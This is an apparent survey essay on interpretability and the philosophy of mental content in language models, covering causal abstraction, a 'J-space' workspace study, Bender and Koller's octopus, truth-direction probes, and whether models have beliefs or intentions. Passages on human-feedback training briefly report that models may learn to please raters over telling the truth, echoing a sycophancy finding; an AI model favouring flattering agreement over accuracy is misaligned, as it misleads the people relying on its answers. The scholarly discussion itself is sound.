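Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a narrower version of the problem in 2024, in which the direction that separates the inputs has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a real variable might also lie partly along such a direction, so a result that uses one isn't proven to be an illusion. That reply is fair for the narrower version but weaker for the verbs, where there is independent reason to think that gender and number are unrelated.

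### The case for restricted maps

Defenders of causal abstraction can accept the theorem and still use the method if they restrict the maps. Linear maps are a natural choice because units work with weighted sums, so later layers can easily use information that is stored linearly. A very complicated map may find information that the rest of the network would need many more steps to extract. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks also store some information nonlinearly, which linear maps alone would miss.

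Generalization is a more flexible test. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a nonlinear map with one set of names and tested it with another, its score was low. A map that works by looking up inputs fails on new names, whereas a variable that the network really uses for word order should work for any name. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow.

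This answers the theorem well but does not rule out parasite features. The map for the carry worked on sums that the researchers had not used to fit it, because a direction that separates carries from non-carries usually separates them in new sums too. Detecting a parasite feature requires checking whether the network needs the activations for the task, and whether unmodified inputs already produce the activations that the proposed variable implies.

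Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, agree that overly flexible methods can find structure that isn't there, but they think causal methods are among the most promising ways to study language in networks. They point out that if having a linguistic rule required a circuit that carries it out exactly, a brain would also fail the test. This may be a good reason to accept approximate matches. But parasite features, which Mahowald helped describe, can match very closely, so accepting approximate matches doesn't help exclude them.

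The strongest cases combine several kinds of evidence. In the analysis of modular addition, researchers could see the circles in the weights, derive the scores and test what happened without each circle, so the analysis did not depend on an alignment map fitted to make swaps succeed. Nobody has yet analyzed in this way everything a large language model does when it adds two numbers or finishes a sentence.

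### A global workspace in language models

According to global workspace theory, specialised processes in the brain work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar organisation in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026), describes consciously accessible brain activity as the part that people can put into words, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

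Gurnee and colleagues started with what the model can put into words. They measured how a small change in the activation vector at one layer would change the vector at the last layer, for the same word or any later one, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text. Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights the model uses to choose words gives a direction for each word in its vocabulary. Activity along that direction tends to make the model output the word at some point, though not necessarily next. The researchers use the name J-space for the set of activation vectors that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

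In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers. While it wrote them, the strongest directions included words related to introspection and words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer.

The researchers report that the J-space has five properties that people associate with conscious access. The model can report what is in the J-space, hold a concept there when asked to, reason with the contents, and use the same content for different tasks. The J-space is also selective, since most of the model's representations lie outside it. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning that it didn't write down. They also tested what effect the contents have by swapping the activity along two words'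 directions while leaving the rest of the activation vector unchanged.

The theorem about unrestricted maps does little to undermine these results, because the directions come from the model's own responses to small changes and were not fitted to make the exchanges succeed. A direction that affects the output could still be one half of a parasite feature, so it matters that the model itself produced "halfway" at a suitable point and that its reasoning got worse when the researchers suppressed the J-space. The carry feature in Llama failed this kind of suppression test.

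The match with the brain is partial. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a language model has no clearly separate processors competing for the workspace. The theory also relies on signals that pass back and forth between brain regions, while the broadcast they found happens in a single pass through the layers. They don't know whether anything in the model corresponds to "ignition", the sudden spread of activity that marks entry to the workspace in the brain. Their method also mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment.

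Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged questions with one of the researchers in May and June while the report was still changing, partly in response to their queries. Their questions may have improved the study, but their commentary does not independently replicate it.

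Even a complete match in organisation would not by itself show that the J-space is identical with a conscious state. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it feels like to have that information. Access consciousness is defined by what information does, so any system with the right organisation would have it. Whether the model qualifies depends on which of the brain's features the definition includes, such as ignition or signals that travel in both directions.

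Any conclusion about feeling requires a further premise, such as Lewis's view that an experience is whatever state has the right causal role. Someone who thinks that experience requires loops or living cells could accept every result about the J-space and still deny that the model feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does.

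## Whether a network's internal states mean anything, 2020 to 2026

A network's internal states might stand for things in the world even if the network feels nothing. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that this can't happen in a system trained only on text. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. When A writes about coconuts, the octopus can send a suitable reply, though it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the signal with one. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes the intended lesson to be that such a system could represent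 only the form of language, not what the language is about.

In the story, A later invents a catapult and describes it to B. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here, because nobody had sent messages about catapults before. Language models now give useful answers about devices someone has just invented, so this part of the argument now looks weak. The part about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction, since a system might give good answers without any of its states being about catapults.

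Goldstein and Levinstein reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about whatever produces the messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. They cite a 2024 experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences of symbols from a process with hidden states. If there are three such states, an observer who sees only the symbols can at best give each state a probability. These three probabilities add up to 1, so they specify a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map from the network's activations recovered these points, even when they formed a fractal.

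This is good evidence that a network can learn about hidden causes from their outputs. However, a different process with the same statistics would have produced the same activations. The octopus could likewise work out a great deal about the pattern behind A's messages, but what makes its hypotheses concern coconuts would still be an open question.

### Content, understanding and belief

Suppose a language model answers "Warsaw" when someone asks for the capital of Poland. We can ask three things about it:

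- Content: does any of its internal states stand for the city, or only for the word "Warsaw"?
- Understanding: does the model know what the word means?
- Belief: does the model take it to be true that Warsaw is the capital of Poland?

Something can have content, beliefs or understanding without having all three. A paper map has content but no beliefs. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, someone who reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic spelling has plenty of beliefs but doesn't understand those words. Bender and Koller were mainly concerned with understanding, but Williams points out that their octopus thought experiment raises a similar difficulty for content.

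### When a match with the world is a by-product

Researchers have found that the structure of activations in text-trained models partly matches the similarities among colours and the positions of places. This seems to offer a way to resolve the difficulty, but Williams argues that it doesn't yet show that the activations represent colours or places, because the match has two other explanations.

A model's activations might match the structure of colours by coincidence, since matches of structure are easy to find, as Newman pointed out. The match might also be a by-product. A model might rely on a match between its activations and the statistics of colour words. Its activations would then match the colours too, but only because people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that partly reflect how those colours look.

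To rule out both explanations, Williams applies Shea's requirement that the system exploit the match, and divides it into two conditions. The network's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the world.

### Adding a vector to get a capital

Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) provided evidence on the first condition. They gave language models a prompt that stated the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. At one stage of processing, the activations favoured the answer "Poland". The model then added a particular vector, $o$, and the activations favoured "Warsaw":

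$$h_{\text{Poland}}+o\approx h_{\text{Warsaw}}$$

The researchers saved this vector and added it during other runs. Activations that would have led to "China" led to "Beijing" instead, and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". This resembles the arithmetic that gives "queen" from "king", except that the model does the adding.

According to Williams, adding the vector had no effect in 37 percent of cases, and in many others it moved the right city up the list of likely words, but not to the top. The method failed less often for some other relations, such as that between a verb and its past tense.

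Williams tentatively suggests that the model works out the step from France to Paris and then takes the same step from Poland. The model may instead have the step stored in its weights and add it whenever a prompt asks for a capital. Either way, the step can work only if the activations are arranged so that it leads from each country to its own capital. The arrangement therefore affects the answer whenever the step works. If the step has no effect, the model presumably finds the capital another way.

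Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's activations first included a component for Texas and then one for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas component with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

These experiments show that the models use relations among their internal states, but not whether those relations stand for facts about countries and cities or for facts about which words go together.

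### If Poland moved its capital

Whether a match explains success depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people are likely to write next, because most people still write "Warsaw".

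Williams wants a reason for choosing one of these descriptions over the others, and like Shea, he finds it in the history that produced the behaviour. A frog snaps the same way at a fly and at a small black pellet, but only catching the fly counts as a success, because catching flies kept the habit going.

Language models first learn by predicting text. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

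$$-\log p(w)$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a text states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, this procedure makes "Sydney" more likely, although the capital is Canberra. Truth affects training only so far as people write true things. On Williams's account, a model with no further training has the task of producing probable text.

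Developers then train many models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers the raters prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers the second network rates highly. If the raters reject false answers because they are false, truth helps explain the model's behavior. Williams concludes that such a model can acquire the task of giving true answers.

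But raters reward what they believe, and in the example they still believe that Warsaw is the capital. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their mistaken view over a correct one. So the task might be to please the raters, often by giving true answers. Williams could reply that a frog is also rewarded by whatever reaches its stomach, yet we still say it is after flies. That reply is fair when the raters know the facts, but weaker when they have to guess.

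In some newer training, developers reward models for writing programs that pass a set of tests, instead of using raters' opinions. Whether a program passes depends on what the computer does when it runs, so the case that the model's task involves more than text is stronger here than in either of the examples Williams discusses.

### Testing facts against word statistics

A model whose only task is to predict text could still represent the world to help it do so. Williams gives the example of a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. When naming a country's capital, the model might start from the correct answer and then adjust it to suit the writer, or it might rely only on word statistics.

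He proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on facts or on word statistics, using cases where the two diverge. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could alter the activations in one layer to match the real capitals more closely, and in a separate test alter them to match the most frequent word pairs. If the model relies on the facts at that layer, the first change should improve its performance more than the second. Researchers must measure performance by predictive accuracy if the model was trained only to predict, and by the truth of its answers if its training selected for truth.

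Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this with two models trained only on text prediction. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from its true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

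Williams has two reservations. The researchers scored answers by whether they were true, although these models had only learned to predict text. They also didn't test whether the models' internal states matched word statistics instead, so the map might have been a by-product of those statistics. A third difficulty is that an intervention can produce the expected answer through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. The experiment is encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that a text-only model exploits a match with geography rather than a match with language about geography.

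### Information that a network uses

In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed that a network's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to do its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. Researchers can test the first condition with a probe and the other two by changing the activations. Her theory does not require the activations to share the structure of what they represent.

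In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple" after the words "I ate these". Suppose a probe can read from the activations whether the noun should be plural. If researchers change the activations from plural to singular and "apple" becomes the likelier word, the model was using the information the probe read. The altered state also misrepresents the sentence as needing a singular noun, and the model makes the corresponding mistake, as we would expect.

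Harding's theory is easier to apply than Shea's because it lets researchers stipulate the task, but this is also its main weakness. In the Poland example, the same activations would represent the capital if the researchers were studying factual answers, and the likely next word if they were studying prediction. This is acceptable if "represents" is only a tool for explaining a model's performance on a chosen task. But if there is a fact about what the state means, the researchers' choice can't determine it, and Williams's search for the task in the model's history is better motivated.

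### The disjunction problem

A state usually carries information about many things at once. Baker and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to edges. Its activity correlates with a bright patch beside a dark one in the image, with the boundary between two objects, and with a bit of surface texture. If carrying information were enough for representation, the neuron would represent all three.

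Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that errors create a further problem for the view that a state means whatever it correlates with best. Suppose a state occurs 100 times, 95 times when someone sees a dog and 5 times when poor light makes a horse look like one. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and is wrong in those five cases. But given the state, the probability of a dog is 0.95, while the probability of a dog or a badly lit horse is 1. On this view, then, the state means "dog or badly lit horse" and is never wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the unwanted meaning is a disjunction ("this or that").

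Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to the Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' claim that networks grow more alike because they approach a common model of reality. Suppose two networks both group badly lit horses with dogs. Their tables of similarities could match perfectly whether the shared state means "dog", "dog or badly lit horse" or "picture that people would caption with the word *dog*". Agreement between networks therefore can't determine what their states are about. Landau and Keren accept the weaker claim that the networks may share a statistical model of whatever produces their data.

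This argument is sound, but the work by Gröger and colleagues that Landau and Keren cite gives it little support. Gröger and colleagues showed that large networks can score as similar by chance, and Landau and Keren treat this as a practical consequence of the disjunction problem. The two problems are different, because correcting for chance helps establish whether two networks really match, but even a perfect match after correction would leave open what the matching states mean.

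Landau and Keren recommend looking at how the rest of the system uses a state. If later stages of a network use a state to decide whether to output the word "dog", and training kept that arrangement because it gave the right word for dogs, there is a reason to count the state's activation by a horse as an error. To find such reasons, researchers have to trace which parts of a network use a state and for what, not only compare activations.

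### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, written with Raphaël Millière, distinguishes five things that people mean by "grounding" a system's representations:

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with perception and movement.
- Relational grounding connects it with other representations.
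- Communicative grounding gives speakers a shared understanding of what they are discussing.
- Epistemic grounding connects it with a store of knowledge.

The octopus lacks sensorimotor grounding for "coconut", but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding matters for whether its states are about coconuts, and that the right kind of causal history can supply it. They think some language models have such a history, especially those trained on human feedback. They largely agree with Williams about those models, but their argument relies on the function a state acquires and doesn't require the state to share any structure with the world.

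They also argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Many current models process images as well as text, but this does not easily answer Bender and Koller, because an image reaches a network as a list of numbers, just as text does. A network that links pictures of coconuts to the word "coconut" has matched two kinds of input, and the disjunction problem arises again for both.

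Donald Davidson illustrated an odd consequence of history-based theories in 1987 with a story about a lightning bolt that accidentally creates an exact copy of a man in a swamp. The copy has no past, so on a strictly historical theory its brain states are about nothing, even though it talks just as the man does. A similar case would arise if a network's random starting weights happened by chance to equal those of a trained model. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts this consequence but thinks the copy would acquire content once it began to learn from the results of its actions. Accepting it seems tolerable because such a case will never occur. An ordinary copy of a trained model doesn't have this problem, because someone made it for what the original had learned to do.

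### Links to a community of speakers

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, look entirely outside the network for the source of its content. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that reads a woman's financial records and social media accounts and outputs the number 550. Her bank refuses her a mortgage because 550 is a poor credit score, and she wants to know what makes the number mean that. The bank shows her ten layers of 128 artificial neurons each, with about 150,000 connections, but nothing in them explains this. With different training data, the same kind of network could have learned to assess people's politics.

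Cappelen and Dever compare her search to examining a banknote's threads under a microscope to find out why it is valuable. The note's value depends on how people treat it. Cappelen and Dever think the number likewise means a credit score because of how the network is connected to its surroundings, including the human credit assessments its designers trained it on. Philosophers call this view externalism, and many hold it about people. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to talk about elms, because other speakers can tell them apart.

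The same reasoning applies to the octopus. It got the word "coconut" from people who use it for coconuts, so its messages may be about coconuts, just as a child's question about a faraway country is about that country. Language models also get their words from human speakers, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that this could be enough for the words to refer.

But referring to a thing is different from understanding the word for it. A person who says "elm" knows at least that elms are trees and can ask someone which trees they are, whereas a parrot that has picked up the word knows nothing about it. Language models are more like the person than the parrot, because they can use a word in new sentences, draw conclusions from it and explain it. Whether these abilities amount to understanding depends on whether understanding also requires some acquaintance with the thing itself,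 which most people don't have with neutrinos, for example.

Externalism also explains less about what goes on inside the network. When the woman points to one artificial neuron and asks what its output of 13,483 means about her, her bank replies that it doesn't mean anything by itself. Credit assessors never used that number, so no community gives it a meaning. To find out whether it stands for late payments, for example, researchers have to examine what the neuron responds to and what it affects. Cappelen and Dever allow that internal states help determine meaning, and in the middle of a network they may be the main factor.

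### Language models as props

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats a language model the way philosophers of science treat a map or a model of a pendulum, as something people use to draw conclusions about something else. He concludes that what a language model represents depends on norms about its proper use, and that neither resemblance nor the user's intentions are enough to determine it. For example, a map of one city still represents that city when someone tries to use it in another.

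Ruyant thinks the makers of a language model set these norms when they select its training texts and adjust its answers. On his view, the model represents a class of appropriate text. When it continues "Venus is a" with "planet", its output stands for the English word, not a kind of astronomical object. He points out that some models divide "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", which are parts of the word but not of anything in the world.

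On this view, a person who talks with a chatbot takes part in a fiction. The model helps the person imagine how a conversation would go, and the person's imagination connects the text to real planets and cities. The text can become real later, as when someone sends an email that a model drafted, much as a planned bridge is a fiction until engineers build it.

Ruyant's conclusion is compatible with those of Harding and Williams, because his concerns how people properly use a model, while theirs concern what a state stands for within the network's own processing. Kelvin's machine represented the tide to the people who read its chart, whether or not its pulleys represented anything. Ruyant's conclusion is also less secure than it looks, because it rests on norms that can change. Developers now test their models for factual accuracy and sell them as tools for looking things up, writing software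 and operating computers. Ruyant would call much of this an invitation to misuse, but if makers and settled practice determine proper use, it is hard to see why these uses should remain improper.

### What a direction must do to count as a belief

A state can represent Warsaw as the capital of Poland without being a belief, because the same content can occur in a guess, a joke or a line in a play. To find beliefs in a network, researchers have looked for a direction in its state space that separates statements the network treats as true from those it treats as false.

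In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for such a direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. If the probe gives a statement the probability $p^+$ and its negation $p^-$, they chose the direction that made this as small as possible:

$$(p^++p^--1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first part is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

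Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that any feature present in exactly one member of each pair meets this condition as well as truth does. When they added irrelevant words to the texts, the method sometimes found a direction for those words instead. Goldstein and Levinstein mention other searches for an internal mark of truth, some of which Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had earlier criticised. Probes trained on plain statements often failed on simple negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of Poland".

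Later probes generalized better. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found directions in a model's activations that separated true from false statements across different subjects. Moving activations along these directions could make the model treat false statements as true. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) found one direction that tracks truth in both plain and negated statements, and a second that reverses when a statement is negated. Probes trained only on plain statements had mixed the two, which explained much of their trouble with negations.

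Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards in 2024 for judging whether a direction in a model's activations represents what the model believes. Its readings should be fairly accurate, they should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out as probably true, the same direction should work across subjects, and the model must use it in producing its answers. These are good standards, but a direction for "most people would say so" could come close to meeting all four, since most of what people say about simple matters is true. The test would have to include false statements that many people accept, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". It would also help to ask the model to play someone who thinks the earth is flat. If the direction tracks what the model believes and not what it is about to write, the reading for "the earth is round" should stay high while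 the model writes the opposite.

In 2025, David Chalmers proposed a broader goal, propositional interpretability. Most research on the inside of networks looks for concepts, such as a direction that responds to dogs. But knowing that "dog", "man" and "bites" are all active doesn't show whether a network is processing a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog, or whether it is asserting the event, doubting it or wishing for it. Chalmers wants researchers to identify whole propositions and the system's attitude to each, and ideally to log them over time. He uses the terms for these attitudes broadly, to avoid prejudging whether machines have beliefs in the full sense.

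Nobody can yet produce such a log. The nearest thing may be the "activation oracles" that Adam Karvonen and colleagues described in work that Goldstein and Levinstein cite. These are language models trained to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. An oracle's answers need independent checks, because it could infer a plausible answer from the topic alone.

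### Beliefs, desires and intentions together

Goldstein and Levinstein published the fullest assessment so far in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2026. They examine five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation: carrying information, affecting behaviour, supporting familiar patterns of reasoning, sharing structure with the world and arising through selection. They think language models meet all five to a considerable degree, though they discuss failures such as the impossible streets in the taxi networks. They are more cautious about attributing beliefs and desires to the models, because on almost any theory these have to guide action.

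For an interpretationist, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. This view can now be applied to programs that write software. They divide a goal into steps, write and test code, and try something else when a test fails. It's natural to explain this by saying that the program wants the tests to pass and believes that the fault is in a certain file.

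Goldstein and Levinstein raise three doubts. The user supplies the goal, each session starts afresh, and what looks like one goal may be several habits learned at different stages of training. The first two are weak, because an employee also gets goals from someone else, and a person who can't form new memories still has beliefs during a conversation. The third is more serious, because small changes in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour, which is hard to explain by a stable set of desires.

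They suggest two replies to it. Each conversation might be a separate agent with its own goals, or the model might have a single lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads to different behaviour in different settings. Almost anything a model does can look like an attempt to please someone, so defenders of the second reply would have to say in advance what the model would do if it had some other goal.

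Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that has a certain content and plays the right part in producing behaviour. The philosopher Grace Helton adds that nobody believes something unless they could change their mind in response to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that a language model can change its beliefs in a limited way, even though its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If someone tells a model that Poland's capital is now Kraków and shows it the news report, it can answer "Kraków" for the rest of the conversation, but the change doesn't last beyond that conversation.

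Researchers have also found some evidence of states that work like intentions. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, activations for a possible rhyme appear before it begins the second line. When the researchers replaced these with activations for another word, the model often wrote a different line that led up to the new word. The activations represented a word the model had not yet written and helped cause the model to write it, which is a large part of what an intention does. However, they lasted for only one line of verse, and most things people intend to do take longer.

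### Which of the four relations these positions need

The positions differ in whether they depend on identity, on reduction or on exploited structure.

| Position | Identity? | Reduction? | Exploited structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | No | No | Yes |
| Harding | No | No | No: information that the network uses is enough |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | No | No | No: a function acquired in training is enough |
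| Cappelen and Dever | No | No | No: links to surroundings and speakers are enough |
| Ruyant | No | No | No: norms of use are enough |
| Representationalism about belief | Token identity: each belief is some internal state | No: Fodor held this view and rejected reduction | Only if content requires it |
| Interpretationism about belief | No | No | No: a pattern of behaviour is enough |

Harding, Williams, and Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain content without appealing to meaning, which is a reduction in a looser sense than Nagel's. But they explain it by a network's task or history as well as by its activity. Suppose two networks, one trained on credit records and the other on records of how people voted, ended up with the same weights. The same input would produce the same activation vector in both, yet the vector could stand for default risk in one and political leaning in the other.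 If so, no type of content can be identical with a type of activation.
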